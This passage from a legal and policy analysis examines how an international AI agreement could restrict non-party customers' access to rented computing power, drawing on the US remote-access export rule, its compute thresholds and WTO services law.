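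Under BIS's reading of "for", whether a cloud operator needs a licence may also depend on what its customer later does with a model, which the operator can hardly know in advance. Say a French firm rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, trains a model on them and sells a copy to a company in Shanghai. On BIS's explanation, the Malaysian operator may need a licence, although its customer is French. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes the rule as covering remote access used to train models for such companies. If the French firm instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the Shanghai company gets the same model, but it is unclear whether the French firm has "provided" it.

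An AI agreement should probably forbid any access that lets a non-party customer train or fine-tune models on chips above a stated performance, whoever made the chips, and deal with the supply of finished models in a separate article. The agreement should also cover colocation, in which a customer owns the servers and rents only the space, power and cooling. A ban on cloud services alone would not apply to a non-party company that already has its own servers in a party's territory, because the company isn't renting computing power.

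### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS did not convert its threshold into a number of chips, so *BIS Buys a New Toaster* did. A data centre exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s, which would require 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

Dividing the threshold by a bit length of 16 gives the chips' speed:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

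That is the chips' peak speed. At 40 per cent of peak, a slightly more cautious assumption than the 50 per cent used earlier, they perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4. A customer with 12 million TPP would need about 53 years for a training run of that size. To finish in 100 days, it would need 193 times that capacity, or roughly 146,000 H100s.

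The threshold looks very strict compared with Grok 4 but lax compared with the Scher draft. The same 758 chips would reach that draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. They would reach 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, in about 116 days. Training at 8 bits would roughly halve these times. The US threshold therefore keeps a covered company far from the largest training runs but still lets it build a fairly capable model each year without a licence. BIS justifies the amount as a level of computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, which is a wider aim than stopping the very largest runs.

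WilmerHale call the threshold notably low and expect it to catch more companies than the Diffusion Rule would have. That rule let each buyer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a licence, which the White House described at the time as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. However, that allowance was for chips the buyer would keep, so a buyer that used it in full for three years would have ended up with 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100s. The new threshold instead caps what covered companies can use at any one time and does not grow from year to year.

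The two amounts also concern different customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the rule's exceptions as easing exports to destinations that do not raise national security concerns. The allowance was never meant for Chinese companies. According to JD Supra, a buyer had to provide a certificate and tell BIS when it reached the yearly maximum, and any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 202 H100s, needed advance notice. An AI agreement could use a similar arrangement to spare small foreign customers, allowing modest amounts without a licence while still keeping a record of them.

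### One limit for a whole data centre

The US threshold applies to the combined access of all covered companies at a data centre or linked group of data centres, not to each customer separately. Oddly, several small covered customers can therefore exceed it together, while one large customer can stay below it by spreading its use across unlinked data centres.

Twelve university groups from a covered country might each rent 64 H100s in the same data centre. Each group would have about 1 million TPP, a modest research cluster. Together they would have 12.2 million, which would put the data centre over the threshold, so it would need a licence to serve them. A single developer could instead rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. The developer would have 7,000 chips in total, but each operator would be providing only 11.1 million TPP, so none would need a licence under the threshold.

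Training one model across ten distant sites is slow and awkward because the chips must exchange data constantly, but the developer could easily use the sites for separate experiments. If the developer joined them with its own software, the sites might become "linked", and every operator would be over the threshold without knowing the others existed. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and how it adds up sites, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for covered customers from the rest.

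A treaty could avoid both results by counting per customer and treating all companies under the same ultimate parent as one customer. The universities would each stay below the limit and the developer would not. This only works if providers or a public authority can combine records from different companies. The US approach at least lets each operator calculate the total from its own records.

### Capacity, total computation or share

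A practical advantage of a capacity limit, such as the one in the US rule, is that the provider knows when it signs the contract whether the customer will exceed it. But the limit doesn't restrict duration, so a customer just below it can train for as long as it likes.

A limit on total computation, such as the one in the Scher draft, is closer to what parties care about, because the size of a training run is a better guide to the resulting model than the number of chips, but it is harder to apply. A provider of raw capacity sees GPU-hours and has to guess how efficiently the customer uses them. To be certain that no customer exceeds 10^24 FLOP, it would have to assume that the chips run at full speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 customer could then reach the limit after about 140,000 GPU-hours, or less than six days on 1,000 chips. Many customers would use that many GPU-hours without exceeding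 the limit, and the provider would have to ask each of them for an explanation. A developer can also stop a training run halfway, download its files and continue with another provider, so that neither provider sees the whole run.

The third method measures the amount as a share of the data centre, as in BIS's 50 per cent test under the 2023 control. A share is easy to calculate, but it permits very large rentals in a large data centre. For example, a tenant could use 49 per cent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s without the share test alone requiring a licence. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those 49,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten months.

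The two US tests complement each other. In a data centre with less than 24 million TPP in total, about 1,516 H100s, a tenant can use more than half the capacity while staying under the new threshold of 12 million, so only the older test covers it. In a larger data centre, the tenant reaches the new threshold first.

All of these limits become outdated, for different reasons:

| Limit | As chips improve | As algorithms improve |
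|---|---|---|
| Capacity in TPP | Fewer and cheaper chips exceed it, so it catches more ordinary customers | Customers below it can train more capable models |
| Total FLOP in a run | The number means the same, but more customers can afford to reach it | Models trained below it become more capable |
| Share of a data centre | Half a data centre contains more computing power | The permitted half can produce more capable models |

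Better algorithms can greatly increase what a customer can do within a fixed threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After six years, a customer at the US threshold could achieve in one year what would originally have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The 53 years in the earlier calculation would shrink to less than one. Over the same six years, faster chips would bring more ordinary businesses up to the threshold, and they would press for a higher one while the safety case for a lower one grew stronger.

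A limit based on power has a similar problem. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. Inspectors can check electricity use more easily than chip counts. But servers containing 758 H100s need only about one megawatt, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt, so a fixed limit in megawatts allows more computing over time.

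The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. This cap grows with the US market without being amended, but it has no absolute ceiling, so it is a poor fit for a treaty about dangerous amounts of computing. The rule also sets a fixed limit per chip, under 21,000 TPP, which allows the H200 (15,832) but not the B200 (36,000). A per-chip limit makes large runs more awkward, but a customer can compensate by using more chips.

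An AI agreement may work best with two thresholds. Above a low capacity threshold, providers would have to identify the customer and keep records. Above a limit on total computation, the customer would also need a licence. Providers can apply the capacity threshold without knowing anything about the job, and their records make the computation limit easier to check. Both numbers belong in an annex that the parties review at least once a year.

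### Who counts as a non-party customer

A drafter could classify customers by location, headquarters, ultimate owner or nationality, which for a company means the state where it is legally set up. These four tests give different results even for ordinary customers. In the table, state P has joined the agreement and state N has not.

| Customer | Present in N | Headquarters in N | Ultimate parent in N | National of N |
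|---|---|---|---|---|
| N company that works from home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its subsidiary, set up and run in P | No | No | Yes | No |
| Subsidiary in N of a carmaker from P | Yes | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Researcher from N at a university in P | No | No | No | Yes |
| Engineer from P on a business trip to N | Yes | No | No | No |

Presence is the easiest test to apply, because the provider already has a billing address and the network address from which the customer logs in. But it works best as a warning sign, because a customer can easily evade it by routing its connection through another country, and because it also catches travelling engineers, whom the restriction isn't meant to stop.

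The US rule is based on the headquarters of the customer and of its ultimate parent. It would cover the first two customers in the table and probably the third, if the carmaker's subsidiary counts as having its own headquarters in N. BIS already applied this test to chip sales before the Diffusion Rule, and Crowell & Moring explain that it therefore remained in force when BIS stopped enforcing that rule. A drafter who adopts it would be using a test that exporters already know.

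However, a company can move its headquarters, so BIS say that data centres must ask about direct and indirect ownership or control to prevent companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". It is less clear how far this changes the test itself, because the licence requirement refers only to headquarters and ultimate parents, while the note on customer checks refers to ownership and control. Holland & Knight think the note appears to read "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day go further and describe the covered customers as those located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled by persons in the listed countries. A company in P with a 30 per cent shareholder from N who appoints most of the board would be covered only if the test includes control.

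A percentage would be more definite, but a broad ownership test can be politically hard to keep. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on named companies to foreign affiliates at least 50 per cent owned by those companies. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, BIS suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, and in exchange China suspended the global implementation of its export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). Parties that adopted an ownership test against non-parties with similar leverage should expect the same pressure to trade it away.

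Nationality is a poor test for individuals. It would bar the researcher from N, who works under the university's supervision and P's law and may have left N precisely to do so. It would also conflict with anti-discrimination rules in many countries. The US rule does not use nationality. The test is easier to justify when a person rents in their own name, because an individual has no headquarters, but residence would work nearly as well.

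The subsidiary in P is the hardest case, and the right answer depends on the aim of the restriction. P's authorities can inspect the subsidiary, fine it and enforce the treaty's limits against it as they can with a local firm. If the aim is to keep dangerous training under supervision, there is no strong reason to refuse it service. But the subsidiary may send the finished model to its parent, which is under no limit, and N has less reason to join if the subsidiary's owners can get all the computing power they want through P. A treaty could let such subsidiaries rent below the threshold and require a licence above it, on condition that the weights stay in P. A provider of managed training that keeps the weights on its own machines could enforce that condition, but a provider of raw capacity mostly could not.

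Whichever test the parties choose, they should apply it to a dated list of non-parties that the treaty's secretariat publishes. A provider in Kenya could then check the list, as US exporters check Country Group D:5, instead of working out for itself whether another state's ratification has taken effect.

### Research, health and small users

The US rule exempts one purpose. A data centre needs no licence for computing power that covered companies use exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", software that picks products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. According to WilmerHale, the system must be designed and used only to "rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. Whoever relies on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS exempts these systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

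The exception does not cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). An online shop that ranks shoes for its customers qualifies, but it may lose the exception for the whole system if it adds a feature that writes a short description of each pair. This limit has a purpose, even if it seems harsh, because the chips that rank shoes can also train a language model. An operator that rents out 5,000 H100s for recommendations has only the customer's word, and perhaps some patterns in the machines' activity, as evidence that the chips are not being used for anything else.

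The rule has no exemption for research or health, so a hospital or laboratory needs a case-by-case licence unless its use stays below the threshold. An AI agreement would have more reason to include such exemptions, since its restriction might apply to most non-parties rather than to 22 embargoed countries.

Drafters can attach an exemption to the user or to the purpose. A provider can easily consult a list of recognised hospitals and universities, but a government could ask a listed university to train a model on its behalf. A purpose such as "medical research" is harder to fake for long, but also harder to check. A health exemption carries little risk when a hospital uses the provider's own software to read scans, because the provider knows what the chips are doing. If the hospital rents raw capacity instead, the provider knows no more about its work than about any other customer's. A health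 exemption could therefore be generous for managed services but cap the amount of raw capacity.

Research is harder to exempt because developers also learn to build advanced models through it, so exempting all research would defeat the restriction. Allowing each institution a fixed yearly amount of compute, provided it publishes the results, would protect most academic work. AI safety projects that needed more could apply for a licence.

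For small users, an exemption by amount is better than one by type. Each customer, counted together with its parent and affiliates, could be allowed to use up to 1 million TPP at a time without a licence, or 63 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these would take about fifteen months to reach 10^24 FLOP. This would spare hospitals and small firms that have little to do with advanced AI from needing a licence, and the licensing office would have far fewer applications to review.

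### Ending existing services

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, the 90-day deadline in § 744.24(b)(3). It is not obvious what happens to an operator that applied in December and has heard nothing by mid-February. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

The rule does not specifically define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves open important questions about which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A contract signed in October 2026 for machines that start work in January 2027 might not qualify, because the data centre was not yet "providing" anything when BIS published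 the rule.

Ninety days gives a business little time to move its accounts and customer records, but it is long enough for a large training run. A developer using 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would complete about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is three times the ceiling in the Scher draft and about as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers who learn of the deadline in advance would also hurry to start their largest runs.

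A treaty should therefore set different wind-down periods for different uses. It could forbid new training runs above the limit from the first day, require customers to stop existing ones within perhaps two weeks, and allow six months or more for ordinary computing and the return of data. Providers of raw capacity cannot always tell these uses apart, but they can at least refuse to give affected customers more capacity during the wind-down, which would stop the rush for extra machines.

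### States that joined but rejected an amendment

If the parties tighten the agreement later, some will accept the change and others will not. The Montreal Protocol limits this problem by letting its parties adjust the timetable for a chemical already under control through a decision that binds all of them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI agreement could similarly let the parties lower a FLOP ceiling or a TPP threshold through a decision that binds everyone, and keep amendments for new subjects. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms, because other states would have a say over limits on their industry.

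Under the Montreal Protocol's rule for amendments, a state is a non-party only for the controls it has not accepted. This is fair and encourages partial membership, but it suits chemicals better than computing power. Customs officers can tell one chemical from another, but the same H100 can both train and run models. If a state accepts the limits on training and rejects a later amendment on inference, a provider of raw capacity can't easily let that state's customers train models without also letting them run models. It could offer them managed training only, or treat them as full non-parties for raw capacity above the threshold.

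If the parties lowered the training ceiling by amendment, say from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the ratifying states could apply the new ceiling to every job on their territory, whatever the customer's nationality. They would need no special rule for non-parties. But a developer from a state that had rejected the amendment could still do its larger runs at home and rent compute abroad for everything else, so states that wanted to press the others to ratify would have to restrict the developer's access further.

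Legislatures often take a year or more to ratify an amendment, and a state that is slow to ratify should not lose access like one that has refused. The agreement could treat a state as a party to the amendment until a fixed date if the state has declared that it intends to ratify, already observes the new limits and submits data to prove it. Without such a clause, providers would have to stop serving customers from every state whose legislature had not approved the amendment by the day it took effect.

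## Testing the restriction against the WTO services agreement

A non-party whose companies can no longer rent computing power abroad might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Most states that could stay outside an AI agreement are WTO members, including China and Russia, though Iran and North Korea are not. The complaint would rely mainly on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which limits how WTO members may treat foreign services and the companies that supply them. The GATS protects foreign customers much less. A party can therefore lawfully refuse most non-party customers, but it can easily break the GATS by treating cloud companies differently based on who owns them.

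### What the GATS covers

The GATS, an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, applies to government measures "affecting trade in services". In a 1997 dispute over European banana imports, the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, held that "affecting" is broader than "regulating" or "governing". The GATS therefore covers a law that forbids data centres from serving certain customers, even if the government adopted it for security reasons. It does not cover services that a government supplies neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers, which might include a national supercomputer that gives free time to universities.

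The GATS divides trade in services into four modes of supply. In cross-border supply (mode 1), the service travels from one country to another, as when an architect in Lyon emails drawings to a client in Nairobi. In consumption abroad (mode 2), the customer receives the service in the supplier's country, as a tourist does in a hotel. In commercial presence (mode 3), a company sets up in another country, as when a bank opens a foreign branch. Mode 4, in which people travel abroad to supply a service, hardly matters for data centres.

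Some duties apply to every service. The most important is most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, which requires a WTO member to treat services and suppliers from any other member no less favourably than like services and suppliers from any other country. Other duties apply only to sectors a member has listed in its schedule of commitments. For each listed sector and mode of supply, the member states how far it promises market access and national treatment. Market access rules out quotas and a few similar limits, and national treatment means treating foreign suppliers no worse than its own. In a schedule, "none" means the member sets no limits, and "unbound" means it has promised nothing.

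### Which mode a rental belongs to

WTO members have discussed how to classify online services since the late 1990s without settling the question. Suppose a developer in state N, a non-party, rents servers in state P, a party. The service could be classed as cross-border supply (mode 1), because the developer stays at home and receives the results over the network. It could also be classed as consumption abroad (mode 2), because the computation takes place in P. *The Influence of Cloud Computing Services in GATS' Enforcement* (2025) points out that software always needs hardware to run on. The developer has in effect sent its code and data to P for processing, much as a shipowner sends a vessel to a foreign yard for repair, and trade lawyers treat such repairs as consumption abroad even if the owner stays at home.

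The distinction between modes 1 and 2 matters most for a country that wants to restrict what its residents buy from abroad, because it may have made different promises for each mode. It matters less for P, which wants to restrict what its data centres sell. Under guidelines that WTO members adopted in 2001, a mode 1 commitment covers services that enter the member's territory, and a mode 2 commitment covers the member's own consumers when they buy abroad. On that reading, P's commitments under these two modes do not cover sales to N's customers.

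### How the WTO classifies rented computing power

Most WTO members wrote their schedules using a 1991 classification list that refers to a United Nations classification of products. The list includes data processing under "computer and related services". The UN notes on data processing mention the rental of computer time, and the UN classification has a separate class for time-sharing, because companies in the mainframe era often rented hours on someone else's machine. A customer who rents H100s by the GPU-hour is buying much the same thing, so data processing is the natural category for raw capacity and probably for managed training.

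Other services are harder to classify. Access to a hosted model could be data processing, a database service or online information processing, which is a telecommunications service. Renting whole machines may be equipment leasing, and colocation is partly building rental. Peng's *Data-Driven Platform as Service* describes a similar dispute over Google's search engine, which commentators have assigned to several categories although it fits none perfectly.

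P could not avoid a commitment on data processing by arguing that nobody had AI training in mind in 1994. As Peng recounts, the panel in *US – Gambling* found that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*, China argued that its commitment on distributing sound recordings could not include online music, a business that did not exist there when it joined the WTO. The Appellate Body disagreed because the words in China's schedule were generic and their meaning could change over time. Peng objects that this reasoning, taken to an extreme, would automatically update old commitments with each new technology. That objection has some force for chatbots but less for renting computer time, which the negotiators knew about.

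The United States and the European Union have both entered "none", meaning no limitations, for data processing under the first three modes. China's 2001 accession schedule also lists data processing and time-sharing. Many developing countries have promised much less. *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services* (Adlung, 2014) reports that WTO members on average have made commitments in no more than a third of all service sectors, compared with about two-thirds for developed countries. A party's exposure therefore depends on the entry for computer services in its own schedule.

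### Why the GATS leaves governments free to restrict exports

Rudolf Adlung's paper examines how the GATS applies to exports, and he knew of no comparable earlier study. He starts with the treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose Article XI prohibits governments from restricting exports other than by duties, taxes or charges, with a few exceptions such as critical shortages of essential products. The GATS has no equivalent prohibition, so a government that has made no commitment for a service may ban all trade in it, as long as it respects MFN treatment.

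MFN treatment is also narrower for services. Under the GATT, it covers export rules, so a government cannot freely allow a product to go to one member and not to another. Under the GATS, it covers only the treatment of foreign services and suppliers. Adlung concludes that the GATS does not discipline, as such, measures that discriminate between "potential target markets or recipients". P may therefore let its data centres serve customers in another party, state Q, while refusing customers in N. Market access and national treatment commitments likewise protect only other members' suppliers, so even a full commitment on data processing does not stop P from restricting its own companies' exports.

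The exception concerns foreign-owned companies established in P. Adlung relies on two panel rulings. In *Mexico – Telecoms* (2004), the panel observed that the definition of commercial presence does not limit where the customer is, so a foreign company established in Mexico may also serve customers in the United States. The panel in *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012) agreed that such a company may "supply a committed service to a foreign recipient wherever located", subject to any limitations in the schedule. In a footnote, the panel gave the example of data processing, where a mode 3 commitment lets a foreign company established in a member's territory process data for a customer abroad. A foreign-owned cloud company in P with customers in N fits this example almost exactly.

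P would then have less power over foreign-owned cloud companies than over domestic ones. It could order a domestic company to refuse customers in N, but a company in P owned by investors in N could keep serving them. Adlung notes that this gives foreign suppliers an advantage over domestic competitors.

Governments apparently did not foresee this. Adlung checked the relevant entries in members' schedules and found none that specifically reserved a right to restrict exports. In the sectors he sampled, members had left unbound about a third of mode 1 entries, less than a tenth of mode 2 entries and almost no mode 3 entries. Peng reports that only 15 per cent of mode 3 market-access commitments are completely free of limitations. But the usual limitation, such as a cap on foreign shareholding, would not help P because it restricts who may own the company, not whom the company may serve.

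Charges are less risky than bans. Adlung reads the agreement as allowing a government to impose fees that deter foreign customers, even in a fully committed sector, provided the fees do not disadvantage foreign suppliers. A party could therefore tax computing power sold to non-parties. The tax would do little to stop a well-funded developer or a government laboratory, but it would preserve some incentive to join.

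### How far to trust this reading

Adlung (2015), in the journal version of *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services*, still finds that the GATS offers "particularly broad scope" for measures on exports. EconPapers, an economics index that covers legal writing poorly, records one citation of the article. Lawyers do not seem to have tested the argument much, and no WTO ruling has applied it to a ban on serving particular countries.

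The argument about customers closely follows the treaty's wording, but many business customers are also service suppliers. A bank, a hospital chain or an AI company rents computing power to provide its own services, and Adlung does not discuss whether refusing to serve such a customer also counts as treating it less favourably as a supplier.

The argument about foreign-owned companies rests on panel rulings that the Appellate Body never reviewed. It also depends on how one reads the market-access article, which prohibits only six types of limit. The relevant ones concern the number of suppliers, the total value of transactions and the total quantity of output. In *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote betting as a quota of zero. A ban on serving N is only partial, because the company can still sell without limit to everyone else. Adlung thinks the article also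 covers limits on part of a market. He infers this from the panel's reading of the word "total" in the same dispute, on which the Appellate Body did not rule. If he is right, a ceiling in TPP or FLOP would look even more like a quota than a ban does, because it sets a numerical maximum.

Adlung also suggested in 2014 that export restrictions do less harm in services than in goods, because customers can often switch to another supplier, especially online. A customer who needs thousands of advanced chips now has far fewer alternatives, so his observation that the gap had caused no trade friction may not hold for much longer.

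Under WTO law, a party would be safer passing a new statute that forbids the compute rental itself than restricting shipments of chips, as the US remote-access rule does. Chips are goods, so a country such as Malaysia could challenge the US rule under the GATT's ban on export restrictions. A statute on rentals would come mainly under the GATS, which has no such ban.

### Five ways to apply the restriction

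The table gives the likely results, leaving aside any defence, for five measures P might adopt. Q is another party to the AI agreement, and all three states are WTO members.

| P's measure | Main GATS rule | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing customers in N | MFN treatment | Lawful for P's own providers | High |
| Forbidding an N-owned cloud company in P to serve its parent | Market access under mode 3 | Breach if P has committed data processing | Moderate |
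| Excluding N-owned resellers | MFN treatment | Breach | Fairly high |
| Cutting off an AI company from N that sells services in P | MFN and national treatment | Probably a breach | Low |
| Exempting suppliers from Q | MFN treatment | Breach | High |

**Refusing a customer in N.** N's developer is the recipient of a service supplied from P, so N has no supplier whose rights P has infringed. If investors in Q own the provider in P, Q may have a claim, but it has accepted the same restriction and is unlikely to sue over it. The risk is a claim by a second non-party whose cloud companies have data centres in P and lose business with customers in N.

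If P forbids an N-owned cloud company to serve its parent, N has both a supplier in P and a customer at home. If P has made a full mode 3 commitment on data processing, Adlung's table of export measures classes the ban as "not permissible". Without a commitment, N could still argue that the rule discriminates in practice, because a Q-owned cloud company may serve its parent while an N-owned one may not. P would answer that it applies the same list of forbidden customers to every provider. That answer is decent but not conclusive, since the Appellate Body accepted in the banana dispute that a rule can violate MFN treatment through its effects.

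Blocking the parent's payments would not avoid the problem, because Article XI of the GATS forbids restrictions on international payments for current transactions that relate to a member's commitments. If P instead requires a licence for a service on which it has made a commitment, Article VI obliges it to decide on a complete application within a reasonable time, so leaving applications unanswered would add a second breach.

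**Excluding N-owned resellers.** A reseller is itself a service supplier, so P would be discriminating against a foreign supplier because of its ownership. If P admits resellers from Q but not from N, the MFN obligation applies whether or not P has made commitments. If P has committed the sector, N can also bring claims under market access and national treatment. P could pursue the same aim more safely by giving every reseller the same duties and excluding those that break them, whoever owns them.

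**Cutting off an AI company that sells services in P.** Suppose a company in N rents servers in P to run a translation service for customers in P. Refusing it computing power affects a foreign supplier in P's own market. AI companies from Q can still rent servers there, so N's company faces worse conditions of competition. N would have a reasonable claim under MFN treatment, and another under national treatment if P has made commitments on the service the company sells.

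A market-access claim would be weaker, because under a footnote in the WTO agreement, the rule on total output does not cover limits on inputs. P could also argue that it regulates the company's purchases, not its sales, and that the company can run its service from servers elsewhere. No ruling settles how a panel would weigh these points. N might try to extend the claim to a company that sells only to third countries, because the definition of cross-border supply refers to trade between any two members. That reading seems strained, but the wording does not rule it out.

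**Exempting suppliers from Q.** Parties may want to exempt each other's cloud companies from licensing or inspection, since those companies already follow the AI agreement at home. MFN treatment forbids this, because P must extend any advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to suppliers from all WTO members and so cannot make it depend on joining another treaty. The GATS allows preferences within trade agreements that liberalise services, but an AI agreement would not qualify, because it would neither have substantial sectoral coverage nor remove substantially all discrimination between its members in the sectors covered.

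Article VII offers a better route. It lets a member recognise licences and certificates from particular countries, by agreement or on its own, if it gives other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate the same treatment. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues could fit this if it allowed recognition of licences from any state with equivalent rules, including states that had not signed the AI agreement. P could then exempt a company from Q because of its licence, but could not keep N out merely to punish it for not joining.

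### Whether suppliers from parties and non-parties are alike

MFN treatment applies only between "like" services and suppliers. P could argue that a company working under the AI agreement's safeguards is unlike one working under none. The closest precedent is *Argentina – Financial Services*, decided on appeal in 2016. Panama had complained about eight tax, financial and registration measures that Argentina imposed on suppliers from countries it did not list as cooperative in exchanging tax information.

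The panel found suppliers from cooperative and non-cooperative countries to be "like" because of their origin. Third World Network reported that the Appellate Body reversed this finding. The Appellate Body accepted that a complainant can rely on a presumption of likeness when a measure distinguishes suppliers exclusively by origin. But the panel had not found that Argentina's measure did so, since a country's place on the list also depended on that country's own rules. The Appellate Body reasoned that the panel should then have examined whether the suppliers competed, considering factors such as the characteristics of the service and customers' preferences.

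This helps P somewhat, because a list of non-parties also reflects the rules that each state applies. Delimatsis and Hoekman, in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, accept the Appellate Body's result but criticise its arguments. They warn that likeness may now depend on domestic regulation, which invites confusion and more disputes. Case law offers little further guidance because, as *WTO Appellate Body Report in Argentina* notes, there are few rulings on MFN and national treatment under the GATS.

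P would still need evidence about competition. If hospitals in P prefer AI services that have passed the treaty's safety checks, P can argue that unchecked services are different. The argument is much weaker for resellers, because two companies that rent out the same H100s at the same price clearly compete, whether or not their owners' governments have signed the treaty.

Argentina's list also shows what to avoid, because the panel found that it included both countries that exchanged tax information and countries that did not. White & Case add that Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list after the dispute began, although Panama had no agreement to exchange information with Argentina and was not negotiating one. An AI agreement's list would be similarly inconsistent if parties left friendly states off it even though they had not joined, or kept unfriendly states on it even though they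 met every safeguard.

### The general exceptions

If P has broken a GATS rule, it can try to justify the measure under Article XIV. The article permits measures "necessary" to maintain public order, to protect human life or health, or to secure compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the GATS, including laws on safety. The public order exception applies only when there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Preventing an AI system from helping someone build a biological weapon would presumably qualify under several of these headings. Article XIV does not list encouraging other states to join a treaty as a justification.

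P must then show that the measure is necessary, which panels test by comparing it with less restrictive measures that a government could reasonably take. N would point out that P could serve N's customers and monitor them, as Scher and colleagues suggest. P could answer that monitoring may miss the misuse of finished models and does nothing about secret training on N's own chips. Those answers might justify refusing large training runs, but they would not justify refusing a hospital that wants to process scans.

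Article XIV also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail, and disguised restrictions on trade. Argentina lost on this condition. *WTaxO Lesson #1* (Tucker, 2015) reports that the panel rejected both its general-exception defence and a separate defence for financial regulation. The panel objected that Argentina gave cooperative treatment to countries that did not in fact supply the information. In *US – Gambling*, the United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its betting ban protected public morals, but could not show that it applied the ban equally to domestic companies offering remote bets on horse races.

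A party should therefore give access to any non-party that applies and proves it has equivalent safeguards, as Article 4(8) of the Montreal Protocol does. In *US – Shrimp*, a dispute over fishing methods that killed sea turtles, the Appellate Body objected that the United States demanded essentially the same programme from every exporting country. The United States kept its import ban after agreeing to accept other programmes of comparable effectiveness. A party that restricts foreign customers must also impose the agreement's limits on customers at home. Otherwise N can easily portray the safety argument as a cover for protecting local developers.

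### The security exceptions

Article XIV bis lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to services that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, relates to nuclear materials, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph allows action to meet United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security.

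The military clause would justify refusing service to N's defence ministry, and perhaps to a laboratory that trains models for it. The word "indirectly" lets P refuse some other customers, but if it covered every company in N because any advanced model might be useful to an army, the clause would have no limits. The nuclear clause might cover computing for weapons design, which is a small part of what AI developers do.

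A general ban would have to rely on the exception for an "emergency in international relations". WTO panels have interpreted that phrase in several disputes, each time in the matching clause of a WTO treaty other than the services agreement.

In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian limits on its goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia argued that no panel could review a security measure. The panel disagreed and held that the existence of an emergency is an objective fact. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Within an emergency, a member mostly defines its own essential interests, but it must act in good faith and the measure must be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 plainly met the test.

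The panel in *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020) applied the same approach to a dispute over pirated sports broadcasts. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar, and the panel held that this was enough to establish an emergency. It accepted that preventing a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could be part of the policy of cutting ties. But it found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute the pirates, so the defence failed on that point.

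*US – Origin Marking* (2022) concerned a US requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. The United States defended the requirement by citing the erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy. The panel held that an emergency means a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international affairs. It found that US relations with Hong Kong and China did not meet this standard, since trade and cooperation continued in many areas.

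These rulings are poorly suited to an AI agreement, because a state can refuse to sign a treaty while remaining on good terms with everyone who has signed it. The danger the parties fear comes from a technology, and may be grave even without a breakdown in relations. P could argue that a race to build uncontrolled superintelligence is itself a crisis between states, and the argument would be more convincing if N had threatened its neighbours or hidden a large training run. It would almost certainly fail if N were a friendly state whose parliament was slow to approve the agreement. The services bans on Russia are much easier to defend, because there is a war.

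The emergency clause also fits temporary measures better than a permanent treaty duty. It covers action taken "in time of" war or emergency, and members must inform the WTO's services council, as far as possible, when they act and when they stop.

The paragraph on the UN Charter would be the strongest defence if the Security Council ordered all states to stop supplying computing power for certain AI projects. The Council has imposed such general duties before, as in Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires every state to control materials related to weapons of mass destruction. But an AI agreement does not become a Charter obligation merely because many states sign it, and any permanent member of the Council could veto a resolution. The defence would therefore be unavailable for a restriction against a permanent member, the case where parties would most want it.

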